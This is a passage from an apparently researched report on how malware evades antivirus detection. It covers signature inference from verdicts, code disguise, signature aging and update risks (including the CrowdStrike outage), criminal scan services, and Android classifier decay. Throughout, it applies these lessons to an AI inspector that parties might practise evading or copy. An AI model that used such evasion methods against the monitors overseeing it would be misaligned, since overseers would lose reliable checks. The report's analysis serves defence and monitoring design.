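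To find a signature, the researchers encoded part of a virus and checked whether the scanner still detected the virus. If the scanner missed it, the encoded part contained at least some of the signature, and they could narrow the search by halves; otherwise, the signature was elsewhere. The number of tests grows at most in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of lines in the signature and n is the number in the virus. A five-line signature in a hundred-line virus takes a few dozen tests to find. Lowd and Meek's evader needed many thousands of tests to find the best way past a spam filter, because the filter added up evidence from many words and no single change was sure to affect the result.

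The paper gives some of the signatures in full. While the researchers were writing it, one of their own antivirus programs identified that part of the document as a virus and quarantined it. This false positive illustrates that a signature detects matching text, even in a document that can't infect anything.

The results probably exaggerate how well the variants would have evaded scanners in real use, because the antivirus companies had no chance to see them and respond. The viruses were also scripts, which are easier to alter than compiled programs. Christodorescu and Jha tested no harmless files, so a scanner with a lower miss rate may have just flagged more files of every kind.

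### Features that survive disguise

Three years later, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda ran a similar test on compiled programs in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007). They used three worms, which are malicious programs that spread over networks, and four commercial scanners that detected the original version of each worm. They disguised the worms by replacing fixed values in the code, such as the location of the next instruction, with calculations whose results are hard to predict without running the program.

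After the disguise, scanners from Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three worms, and those from McAfee and AntiVir missed one each, leaving four of the original twelve detections. All four depended on bytes in the worms' stored data, which the disguise hadn't changed. When the researchers overwrote the bytes that McAfee's scanner relied on, it missed even the undisguised worms. The four detections had survived by luck, since malware can easily encrypt its data with a new key for each copy.

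Moser and colleagues also tried a research detector designed to ignore such superficial details. It looked for code that requests the name of its own file from the operating system and then copies that file, which is much closer to the defining behaviour of a worm. The detector recognised all three original worms but none of the disguised versions. The disguised worms still copied themselves, but the detector only read their code, and it could no longer follow the program's path, identify its requests to the operating system, or confirm that both requests concerned the same file.

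The disguise had only minor drawbacks for the evader. In tests on ordinary Linux software, it made the code 237% larger on average, and programs that used the processor heavily ran about 50% slower. Of 774 programs, 11 crashed. Moser and colleagues point out that slow code matters less to malware authors because it runs on someone else's computer. They considered flagging any program that showed signs of disguise, but companies also disguise legitimate software to protect it from copying.

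Their main recommendation was to watch what programs do when they run. A virus writer can change a virus's bytes without affecting how it works, but can't remove its ability to copy itself, because that is what makes it a virus. The drawback is a greater risk of false alarms, since many harmless programs copy files but they rarely contain a virus's exact bytes. An AI inspector would face a similar choice between evidence that a party can easily change, such as the wording of a document, and evidence that is hard to avoid leaving but has many innocent explanations, such as payments or the use of computing power.

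Watching a program run also reveals a virus only if the virus acts during that run. Ször and Ferrie mention a virus called Magistr that infected nothing without an active internet connection, so an emulator would have to imitate one convincingly. Other viruses copied themselves only on certain days. If a virus spreads only from Monday to Friday, a researcher could run thousands of infected files on a Sunday and see nothing suspicious.

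## Antivirus updates: how quickly signatures age and what fast release costs

Repacking gives antivirus companies a huge number of new files to handle. *CloudAV* (Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian) cites a Microsoft survey that found more than 45,000 new variants of backdoors, trojans and bots in the second half of 2006, or about 250 a day. Companies responded mainly by releasing signatures more often. How much this helps depends on how quickly a scanner falls behind without updates. Frequent releases are also risky, because each update could break the computers that receive it.

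### Tests with the updates switched off

Virus Bulletin added a test of frozen products to its regular reviews in February 2009. Hawes (2009), in *VB RAP testing*, explains that earlier reviews had fixed the list of samples a few days before companies submitted their products, so companies had time to cover every sample. The new test, called RAP for "reactive and proactive", used four sets of samples. Three contained malware first seen in the three weeks before the submission deadline, one set for each week. The fourth contained malware from the week after the deadline, when companies could no longer change their products.

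Most of the samples came from collections that antivirus labs share with each other daily, so the first three sets measured how well a company kept up with files it should already have had. The fourth measured how well the company's existing signatures and general rules recognised files it had probably never seen. Virus Bulletin averaged the four results into one score, which can hide the difference between these two abilities, as in these two invented products.

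| Invented product | Week −3 | Week −2 | Week −1 | Week +1 | RAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on general rules | 90% | 88% | 86% | 70% | 83.5% |
| Relies on fast signatures | 95% | 94% | 93% | 52% | 83.5% |

The second product is better at catching malware that is a week or more old, but it would do much worse than the first if its updates stopped.

Hawes expected detection to fall slightly over the three weeks before the deadline and more sharply in the week after it. Trial runs followed this pattern overall, but many products did worse on the oldest samples than on those from the last week before the deadline. Hawes attributes such oddities to factors like sample selection and national holidays, and warns readers not to rely heavily on a single set of results. Labs may also reasonably decide to put common malware first and leave an obscure file that is unlikely to turn up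 again, so a missed sample doesn't always mean that the lab was slow.

AV-Comparatives, another testing lab, ran similar tests. It froze 16 products in early February 2009 and tested them on malware from the following weeks. Virus Bulletin's *Latest AV-Comparatives results released* (2009) reports that Avira's product detected the most by some margin but lost marks because the ratings also counted false positives. Microsoft, Kaspersky and ESET got the top ratings. Virus Bulletin's *AV-Comparatives releases latest retrospective figures* (2009) reports that eight of the 16 products got the top rating in the next round, which used more than 23,000 samples from a single week in August. The ratings don't show how much detection fell after the freeze because they include false positives, which makes sense for someone choosing a product.

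AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists two tests a year from 2009 to 2011, then one a year from 2012 until the last in 2015. The later tests took more work. For the 2014 test, the lab froze the products on 7 March and ran malware samples to see whether the products would recognise the malware's behaviour. Because of the effort involved, the report, *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), came out several months later.

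The expense may have helped end the tests. Freezing a product had also become harder, because many products now check files against lists on the company's servers. These products get new information without an update, and testers can prevent this only by disconnecting them, which turns off part of their protection. Hawes had already written in 2009 that testing products with online lists would probably need an entirely different approach.

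### Detection by age of sample

Oberheide and colleagues measured how well fully updated scanners detect malware of different ages. They used 7,220 samples collected in the year to November 2007 and updated ten scanners the day after collection ended. In the last column of the table, a sample counts as detected if any of the ten scanners flagged it.

| When collectors first saw the samples | One scanner, average | Worst and best scanner | All ten together |
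|---|---|---|---|
| Past year | 82% | – | 98% |
| Past 3 months | 74% | 58% and 89% | 97% |
| Past month | 63% | 39% and 84% | 95% |
| Past week | 60% | 40% and 79% | 94% |
| Past day | 52% | – | 88% |

The last row is rough, because the collection grew by only about 20 samples a day on average.

In this test, the average scanner missed about 40% of the past week's samples even with the latest updates. The companies had up to a week to respond to those samples. If the researchers had frozen the scanners a week earlier, the average scanner would presumably have missed more.

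To measure how long a response took, the researchers scanned the same samples with a year of McAfee's signature files, one from each week. McAfee's scanner eventually detected 5,147 of the 7,220 samples, an average of 48 days after collectors first saw them (median 40 days). The true delay was probably longer, because the average leaves out the 2,073 samples that no update caught, and the measured delay for a sample collected in October could not exceed a few weeks.

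The update interval accounts for very little of this delay. With weekly releases, a finished signature waits three or four days on average, so releasing every signature immediately would have cut McAfee's average delay from 48 days to about 44. Most of the delay must have come earlier, because McAfee had not yet found the sample, had not analysed it, or had given other samples priority.

Using several scanners helped far more, because different companies' scanners miss different samples. Adding a second scanner raised average detection of the past week's malware from 60% to 78%, while the tenth added less than half a percentage point. In a campus trial, a user ran a supposed serial-number generator for the game Warcraft 3. The computer's own McAfee scanner missed it, but several of the ten central scanners flagged it. Combining scanners also produces more false alarms. Several flagged PsExec,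 a legitimate program for controlling other computers that a network administrator was using.

The researchers' system, also called CloudAV, kept copies of the files it had checked and a record of which computers had run them. If it recognised one of those files as malware after a later update, it could tell administrators which computers to clean. This doesn't prevent infection, but it limits how long the infection goes unnoticed. An AI inspector could re-examine old records after an update too, but only if the parties let it keep them. In one of the designs described earlier, the auditor deletes the data after reporting.

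### How often evaders repack

Criminals can pay a service to install their malware on other people's computers. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four such services. Prices per thousand computers ranged from $7–8 in the least popular regions, mostly in Asia, to $100–180 in the most popular, often the United States and Britain. The researchers wrote programs that imitated the services' downloaders and, from August 2010 to February 2011, fetched more than a million copies of customers' malware, comprising 9,153 different files.

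In August 2010, the average malware family had a new file every 11 days. The ten families that the researchers downloaded most often, excluding kits sold to many separate criminals, averaged 6.5 days. Two slow families raise that average, and the median is about three days. Securitysuite, a fake antivirus program, changed more than twice a day. The Zlob service repacked its downloader for each request, and the researchers received 27 different files from 27 consecutive requests.

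Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2016) gives an even shorter lifetime for file hashes, with 99% of malware hashes in one large dataset appearing for 58 seconds or less. A hash is a short code computed from every byte of a file, so changing a single byte produces a different one. Verizon concludes that attackers modify their code quickly to avoid detection.

The figure is easy to misread, though, because most of the malware appeared only once, and a file seen once has a measured lifetime of zero even if it was infecting computers elsewhere for weeks. A few files were also far more common than the rest. Unit 42's *2016 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)* (2016), from the research team of a security company that contributed data, describes 38 million network sessions that carried 2.7 million different malware files, an average of 14 sessions per file, although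 files rarely appeared more than a few times. A blocklist of hashes might therefore miss nearly every new file and still stop a fair share of deliveries.

Sharing hashes between organisations would rarely have helped. Verizon compared almost 3.8 million hashes from several contributors and found only about 20,000, or 0.5%, at more than one organisation.

### Why a family outlives its hashes

Caballero and colleagues also ran the downloaded files in a sealed environment and recorded what each tried to send over the network. They used this traffic to make signatures for 57 groups of malware. A signature might describe the parameters in a web request, or the first 16 bytes a program sent to its control server.

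The signatures, which the researchers built from the August downloads, matched 92% of that month's downloads, 86% of September's and 77% of October's. The unmatched 8% in August sent no traffic, and the researchers' checks suggested that these files were corrupt and could not run, so the signatures initially matched nearly every working file. Over those two months, Securitysuite would have gone through well over a hundred hashes at its August rate.

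A repacked program still contacts its control server in the same way. To change that traffic, the malware's makers would have to update both the program and the server without losing the infected computers that still run the old version. That takes much more work than repacking the program. Signatures that only listed server addresses were much less useful in the long run, because malware makers changed addresses all the time.

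The test was easy for these signatures because the malware makers didn't know about them and had no reason to change their traffic. The decline from 92% to 77% therefore came from new customers and ordinary new versions. The researchers used the signatures to sort malware into families, and didn't measure how often they would match harmless traffic. The percentages count every download, including repeats of the same file. The signatures recognised only 36% of distinct files, although a single unrecognised family whose makers repacked it often could have caused much of that gap.

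### From posted disks to a dozen releases a day

In the early 1990s, antivirus companies commonly mailed new signatures to customers on floppy disks, monthly or every few months. The internet later made weekly and then daily releases practical. By 2024 CrowdStrike, which sells security software to large companies and governments, was releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

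Such a pace is possible only if most updates don't change the program itself, like the virus database updates that Ször and Ferrie described. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs a program called a sensor on each computer, and the company changes the sensor's code fairly rarely. Between those changes, it sends out Rapid Response Content, small files of patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for.

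CloudAV removed the signatures from users' computers. A small program on each computer sent new files to a central service, so an update there protected everyone at once. In one computer lab, people launched about 20,500 programs a day but only 217 different ones, so the service had nearly always checked the file already. When it hadn't, a scanner took 1.3 seconds on average to check it. Malware that blocks updates on an infected computer could not stop the central scanners from updating. However, the service needs a network connection, and users have to let their files leave their computers.

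A faulty update can spread as quickly as a good one. In April 2010, a McAfee update misidentified svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run, as a virus. Affected Windows XP computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. A Symantec update had crashed customers' computers in 2007. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), Representative Eric Swalwell recalled that Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally, built a way to restore computers automatically to a working state, and moved code out of the kernel, the core of the operating system. He asked whether CrowdStrike had considered that case when it designed its own process.

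### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that had gone unnoticed for almost five months:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
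2. In March and April the company sent out four sets of patterns for the feature. All of them had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing input.
3. On 19 July it sent out two more sets. One of them had a specific pattern in the 21st field.
4. The sensor looked for a 21st input, read past the end of its list in memory and failed. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

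Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many of those affected belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems stopped working. Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

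CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet received the update. At first, staff had to repair the others by hand. The company introduced an automated method on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online a week later.

CrowdStrike had several checks in place, and the mismatch got through all of them.

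| Check | What it covered | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | 12 cases chosen to represent normal use | Every case had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test in March | Performance on several operating systems | The test pattern matched any value |
| Microsoft's certification | The sensor, with the patterns that existed at the time | None of those patterns used the 21st field |
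| Four earlier sets of patterns | Real use on customers' computers | All four had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator in July | The new patterns, compared with the feature's definition | The definition wrongly promised 21 inputs |

The four earlier successes must have given false reassurance, since none of them used the faulty field. The Content Validator missed the fault because it compared two documents that contained the same error about the sensor. Loading the new patterns onto one test computer would probably have crashed it.

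### Why CrowdStrike released it to everyone at once

CrowdStrike staged its sensor releases, sending each new version first to its own employees, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to Rapid Response Content, which the company regarded as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike says it relied on the March stress test, the Content Validator and the earlier successful releases. This content was also meant for responding quickly to new threats, and staging would have slowed it down.

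But delaying this update by a day would have done very little harm. It was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, and it used a feature that had been on customers' computers since February. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected computers and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staging can delay an urgent update too long. If a company divides its customers into four groups and waits six hours after each, the last group gets the update 18 hours after the first. Securitysuite changed its file about every nine hours, so a hash of one version would be out of date before it reached the last group. The same delay would hardly matter for signatures like those of Caballero and colleagues, most of which still worked after two months. A company could release its longer-lasting detectors in stages and release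 immediately only those that expire within hours. Even those need testing first, since McAfee's faulty signature did its damage with a single false positive.

If an AI inspector has only two users, an update can't be tested on a small share of them first. The parties could instead run the new version alongside the old one on the same records and compare the reports before relying on it. They might also want to keep the model fixed and allow faster changes to its written instructions, since these look less risky than a new model. However, CrowdStrike made much the same distinction between code and content, and one of its content updates still crashed customers' computers.

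CrowdStrike corrected the immediate fault within weeks. By 27 July, its build tools checked that each feature's definition matched the number of inputs in the code. The company also changed the sensor so it could no longer read past the end of the list, with general release due by 9 August. Automated tests now try a specific pattern in every field, and the company tests each new set of patterns before release, even if an earlier set for the same feature passed.

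Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, told Congress that CrowdStrike now releases Rapid Response Content to successively larger groups of customers, so that it can withdraw a bad update before it reaches most of them. Customers also have more control over when they receive it. Two outside firms were reviewing the sensor's code and the release process. According to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*, Meyers said the company was now treating content updates as code. It was still releasing 10 to 12 of them a day, so updates remained frequent, though each now took longer to reach every customer.

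## Secret signatures and the services that test malware against them

Frequent updates shorten the time an evasion works. Antivirus companies also try to make evasions harder to find by hiding how their products decide what to flag. Wressnegger, Freeman and colleagues note in *Automatically Inferring Malware Signatures for Anti-Virus Assisted Attacks* (2017) that companies openly share malware samples with each other but usually treat their signatures as trade secrets. Rivals could copy a published signature, and evaders could read it to see what to change in their malware.

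### What companies hide

Companies can hide their signatures, the weights of their learned models, and any rules that run only on their own servers. Hiding signatures on a customer's computer is difficult because the scanner has to read them. Someone who takes the program apart can often recover them, although this is tedious and has to be repeated for each product.

Some developers hide very little about their scanners. ClamAV is open source, and its developers publish all its signatures. Apple stores signatures for XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS, in a file that Mac owners can open.

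Antivirus software that checks files in the cloud, such as CloudAV, keeps its signatures on central servers, so nobody can extract them from a user's computer. But users still receive verdicts, and an evader can learn a lot from them.

### How much verdicts reveal

Christodorescu and Jha had worked out twelve signatures from scanners' verdicts by 2004. Eric Filiol, a researcher at a French military school, then studied how hard it is in general to extract signatures this way. In *Malware Pattern Scanning Schemes Secure Against Black-box Analysis* (Filiol, 2006), he writes that most new variants come from copycats, who alter existing malware and often test it on commercial scanners to find the patterns they must change. Filiol tried to find these patterns in a wide range of products, and most of them failed to stop him.

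*Evaluation methodology and theoretical model for antiviral behavioural detection strategies* (Filiol, Jacob and Le Liard, 2006) sets out the model behind this work. A pattern has n elements, which may be bytes or behaviours. The variable Xᵢ is 1 if a file still contains element i and 0 if the evader has changed it. The scanner raises an alarm when f(X₁, …, Xₙ) = 1, where f is a rule that combines the elements with "and" and "or". The evader must learn f from the scanner's verdicts on altered copies, much as in Lowd and Meek's problem of learning a spam filter.

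How hard this is depends on f. The table shows three possible rules for a pattern with three elements. Each element can be either present or changed, which gives eight combinations.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Combinations detected, of 8 | Changes needed to evade | Effect of changing one element |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three elements present | 1 | 1 | The alarm stops |
| At least two present | 4 | 2 | None |
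| At least one present | 7 | 3 | None |

If the rule requires every element, changing any one of them stops the alarm, so the evader can find the elements one at a time. If it requires only two of them, changing a single element doesn't stop the alarm, and the evader has to try combinations. The number of combinations doubles with each added element, and fully mapping an arbitrary rule with 20 elements can take hundreds of thousands of tests.

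However, an evader can succeed without working out the whole rule, because changing every element always works. A complicated rule therefore mainly protects against people who can alter only a little of the program. A rule that needs fewer elements will also match more harmless files.

Filiol proposed a partly random scanning scheme, which he says greatly limits what an evader can learn from its verdicts. Copycats could get past it only by working together, and it could help investigators identify them. Presumably, different copies of the scanner check different parts of a larger pattern. If there were 20 separate parts, for example, someone who tested malware on one copy would learn how to evade only a twentieth of the copies in use. But an evader could buy several copies, so the need to work together may be less of an obstacle than it seems.

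### Copying a learned detector

Hiding a model's weights has a similar weakness. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) proves that if a designer can efficiently learn a type of detector from labelled examples, an evader can efficiently learn a close copy from the detector's verdicts. The evader's task may even be easier, because the verdicts come from a detector of that type and so always fit one perfectly, while the designer's examples may not.

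The proof assumes that the evader sees enough verdicts on typical items. A copy that agrees with the original detector on 99% of ordinary files could still be wrong about the unusual file the evader is preparing. The learning method must also work for any mix of items, which is hard to guarantee for large neural networks.

Vorobeychik and Li also considered a designer who switches at random between two detectors. If the designer uses one with probability p, and the two disagree on a share Δ of items, the evader's best copy gives the wrong verdict at a rate of

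Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

If two detectors are equally likely to be used and disagree on 4% of items, the copy is wrong on 2%. But two accurate detectors can't disagree much. If each is wrong on at most 1% of items, they disagree on at most 2%, and the copy is wrong on at most 1%.

The researchers tested this on spam detectors trained on email from the energy company Enron. Switching made copying noticeably less accurate when the detectors had little training data, but the advantage faded with more data because the two detectors became alike. According to their analysis, switching with equal chances is better when attacks are targeted, and using the more accurate detector alone is usually better when they are indiscriminate.

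An attack on an AI inspector would be targeted, which supports the proposal in *Auditor in a box* to choose at random among several agreed models. But the parties would have copies of all the models, so they wouldn't need to infer anything from verdicts. They could look for an item that passes every model. If the models are similar, an item that passes one will probably pass the others.

### Signatures turned against the product's users

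An evader who knows a signature can also put it into a harmless file to cause a false positive. In 2014 the Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of Bitcoin payments, contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned. Microsoft Security Essentials identified the blockchain file as malware and removed it. Wressnegger and colleagues write that it is unclear who or what was behind this.

They then tested whether someone could do this systematically. They took 9,969 malware files that ClamAV and four commercial scanners all detected, and inferred signatures from the scanners' verdicts on altered copies. They checked the method against ClamAV's signatures, which are public. About half of the byte patterns they inferred for ClamAV were almost perfect, and three quarters differed from the real ones by at most 4%.

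The table shows the researchers' results for each scanner. Adding a hash to a different file won't make a scanner flag it, but adding a short byte pattern may. The last column gives the share of byte patterns that still triggered an alarm after the researchers put them into unrelated, harmless programs. The bottom row combines the results for the four commercial products, which the researchers did not name.

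| Scanner | Malware labels studied | Byte patterns | Hashes | Not inferred | Patterns that worked in harmless programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | 1,327 | 28% | 71% | 1% | 95% |
| Product 2 | 277 | 92% | 0% | 8% | 89% |
| Product 3 | 522 | 13% | 62% | 25% | 94% |
| Product 4 | 282 | 33% | 63% | 4% | 58% |
| Product 5 | 586 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 23% |
| Commercial products together | 1,667 | 46% | 41% | 13% | 55% |

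More than half of the commercial byte patterns triggered detection in programs unrelated to the original malware. Many matched incidental material such as compressed data or stored resources. One consisted largely of the Windows product key of Anubis, a system researchers used to analyse malware. Several backdoors checked for this key to determine whether they were running inside Anubis.

In three demonstrations, each with a different scanner, an outsider with no special access to a computer got the scanner to delete or block one of the user's own files. The files were a log of failed logins, a mailbox and a browser's cookie store, all of which contain some text that strangers can supply. Deleting the log would destroy evidence of an attempt to guess passwords.

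The inferred signatures also differed a great deal between companies. Only 5.2% fully overlapped with another product's signature, and 21.9% had nothing in common with any other product's. This helps someone trying to cause false positives, because a mail server's scanner may let through text that triggers a different scanner on the recipient's computer. But evaders have to test their malware on each product separately.

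### Scan4You

Scan4You charged customers a fee to check, in one place, whether antivirus products would detect their files. Paganini (2018), in *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service*, puts the number of products at up to 40. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*, the service operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had at least thousands of users at its height.

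Legitimate scanning services share information about uploaded files with antivirus companies and tell their users so. Scan4You let customers upload files anonymously and promised not to share anything. A malware author could therefore have files detected many times without alerting the antivirus companies.

Prosecutors described two Scan4You customers. One tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers and 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million. The other developed Citadel, a malware toolkit that criminals used to infect more than 11 million computers. Citadel's developer connected the toolkit directly to Scan4You, so users could test their files without visiting the website.

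Researchers at the antivirus company Trend Micro began investigating Scan4You in 2012 and were in close contact with the FBI from 2014. The company's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports that the service went offline in May 2017, after Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs were arrested in Latvia. In May 2018, a federal jury in Virginia convicted Bondars of computer intrusion and two counts of conspiracy.

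The judge later sentenced Scan4you's operator to 14 years in prison, and the court put the losses at $20.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. That figure probably overstates the losses the testing caused, since some of the attacks might have succeeded without it.

### AVCheck

Malware authors still had testing services after Scan4You closed. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck and three related sites, which criminals had been using for more than a decade, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. Some of these sites must have been running while Scan4You was still online.

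The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes AVCheck as one of the world's largest services of its kind. Related sites sold "crypting", which disguises malware so that scanners don't recognise it. Customers could disguise a file, test it and disguise it again if necessary. The Record reports that such services cost from $15 to $1,000, depending on how many tests customers wanted.

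Investigators made undercover purchases and confirmed that the services were designed for crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. They also found email addresses and other data connecting the sites to ransomware groups. In court filings, the FBI said the criminals behind the Ryuk ransomware used Cryptor.biz, one of the crypting sites. The FBI also linked that site to at least 37 other investigations. One person who helped develop Ryuk was linked to accounts at several testing and crypting services.

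Dutch police also set up a fake login page to confront and warn AVCheck's users. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* reports the later arrest of a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on suspicion of operating the service. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) dates the arrest to January 2026, more than seven months after the seizure.

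### VirusTotal as a testing ground

VirusTotal also scans uploaded files with many companies' products, but it shares what it receives. Wressnegger and colleagues got their malware files from its submissions, and *Trident* used VirusTotal's reports on the behaviour of about 91,000 files.

*Trident* cites a study finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public tools such as VirusTotal, read the results and revise the programs until no product detects them. They do this even though each test gives antivirus companies a copy of the file.

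Attackers who test malware on services that share files with antivirus companies may be counting on those companies to respond slowly. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025, and analysts have little reason to prioritise a file that no scanner flags. In Oberheide and colleagues' test, McAfee often took weeks to respond, long enough for many attacks to be over. Still, a shared file can help analysts recognise later versions or trace how the malware developed. Scan4You denied them that help because it did not share the files it tested.

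A party practising on its own copy of an AI inspector would be closer to a Scan4You customer, because nobody else would learn what it had tried. The parties could instead agree to run all tests on a shared computer that keeps a record. The record would help reveal attempts at evasion, but both sides might object to storing their practice material there, and neither could easily prove that it had no private copy of the inspector.

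### Whether secrecy is worth its costs

The evidence that secrecy slows evaders down is mostly indirect. Criminals paid to test their malware, which suggests that they could not easily predict what scanners would detect. Different products' signatures also overlap little, so a malware author who has learned to evade one scanner still has work to do on the next. But testing can cost as little as $15, so secrecy adds little to the cost of an attack that might earn millions. Publishing a rule doesn't always ruin it quickly either, as Mason's SpamAssassin rule lost its effectiveness slowly.

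Secrecy offers much less protection once an evader can buy the product. According to a conference talk described in Virus Bulletin's *Challenging conventional wisdom on byte signatures*, byte signatures fail because this access lets attackers run unlimited tests before they attack, not because of the technology itself. One signature, generated automatically from 19 samples of the Swizzor malware, caught more than 1,000 others, but Swizzor's makers had not yet had a chance to test new versions against it.

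Cloud checking could restore some of the protection, because the company can see which files people submit and can limit suspicious testing. A criminal testing service would have to keep its trial files away from the company's servers, and might then be unable to test the cloud rules. This works only if the company notices the tests, which is harder if evaders spread them over many accounts.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a product works as its maker claims. In 2006 most leading antivirus companies said that their products detected malware by its behaviour. Filiol and colleagues wanted to test this, but taking the products apart was illegal in most countries, and most products had no setting that turned off signatures alone, so they had to infer how the products detected malware from their verdicts.

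They made versions of the MyDoom worm that behaved differently but achieved the same results. For example, one version marked infected computers with a hidden file instead of an entry in the Windows registry. Simple changes like this got past the behavioural detection in every product they tested. They concluded that companies were making very little use of behavioural detection, despite what their advertising said. The experiment covered only one worm, and products have changed a lot since. But researchers still have to study antivirus products from the outside, and *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online* (2025) describes altering Android apps to learn what these products look for.

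Publishing signatures makes errors easier to find but does not guarantee that anyone will fix them. ClamAV's signatures were public, yet 95% of its inferred byte patterns triggered false alarms in harmless programs, a higher share than for any of the commercial products. A SpamAssassin user reported the faulty date rule more than a year before it caused trouble, but the correction never reached the version people were running.

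For an AI inspector, being able to check errors probably matters more than modestly delaying evaders. An email user who loses a message to a secret rule can often ask the sender to try again, but a company or state accused of breaking an agreement needs to know what triggered the accusation. *Auditor in a box* proposes hidden filters that would make practice runs less informative, but a wrongly flagged party would have trouble preparing an appeal without knowing what the filter had detected.

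## Android malware classifiers tested on later years

Antivirus companies reveal little about their products, so researchers who want to know how detectors age often build their own and test them, without updates, on later malware. These tests can cover several years, whereas Virus Bulletin's frozen tests covered only the first week after the last update. Many of the researchers' tests use Android apps because AndroZoo, a public collection at the University of Luxembourg, holds more than 25 million dated apps.

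### How a random split leaks the future

Researchers train a classifier on some of their apps and test it on the rest. Many studies split the apps at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, researchers divide the apps into ten random groups, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been tested once. If the apps date from 2014 to 2016, a classifier tested on an app from March 2014 has already trained on apps from 2016.

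A random split makes the test too easy because malware comes in families of closely related programs. Suppose a family with 100 variants first appears in June 2016. A random split puts about 90 of them in the training data, and the classifier can then easily recognise the other ten. A classifier trained at the end of 2014 and then put into use would have had no examples of the family in its training data.

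Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much difference this makes. They retested two published classifiers on 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, about 10% of them malware, which is close to most estimates of the real share. Both classifiers examine an app without running it. Drebin adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses it contains. MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app's functions call one another. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores.

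| Training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on later apps, test on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The third row covers another common mistake, which is using harmless apps that are newer than the malware. A classifier can then do well by recognising new apps, for instance by their use of functions recently added to Android.

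Only the last row matches real use. Some of the drop from the first row to the last may not be due to age, because the classifiers in the last row trained on apps from one year, while those in the first row trained on a sample from all three years.

Data with an unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decay completely. MaMaDroid's originally reported F1 scores of up to 0.99 came from data that were 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share to 90% in both training and test data, Drebin scored 0.94 on the later years and MaMaDroid 0.96. A program that flags every app would score 0.95 on such data, because 90% of its flags would be correct and it would miss no malware. With 10% malware, the same program would score 0.18.

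Almost all of the decay came from missed malware. The two test years contained about 72,000 apps, roughly 7,000 of them malicious. Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones, while MaMaDroid missed 5,689 and wrongly flagged 274. An operator who judged MaMaDroid by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was working well. The parties to an agreement could likewise mistake an outdated AI inspector's lack of alerts for evidence that everyone was complying.

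### Area under time

A single score for two years doesn't show when a detector got worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore computed a score for each month and combined the scores into a measure called area under time, or AUT:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)]/2, for k from 1 to N − 1.

Here f(xₖ) is the score in month k, usually F1, and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. A detector with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

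Suppose a detector's F1 scores over four months are 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the mean of those three averages is the AUT, 0.70. A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT. If the operator needed a score of at least 0.75, the first detector would need an update in the third month, and the second would never be good enough. AUT is therefore useful for ranking detectors, but choosing an update interval also requires the monthly scores.

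Over the 24 test months, Drebin's AUT was 0.58 and MaMaDroid's was 0.32. A neural network later called DeepDrebin, which used Drebin's features, had the highest AUT at 0.64, although Drebin did better for the first few months.

### Four years without an update

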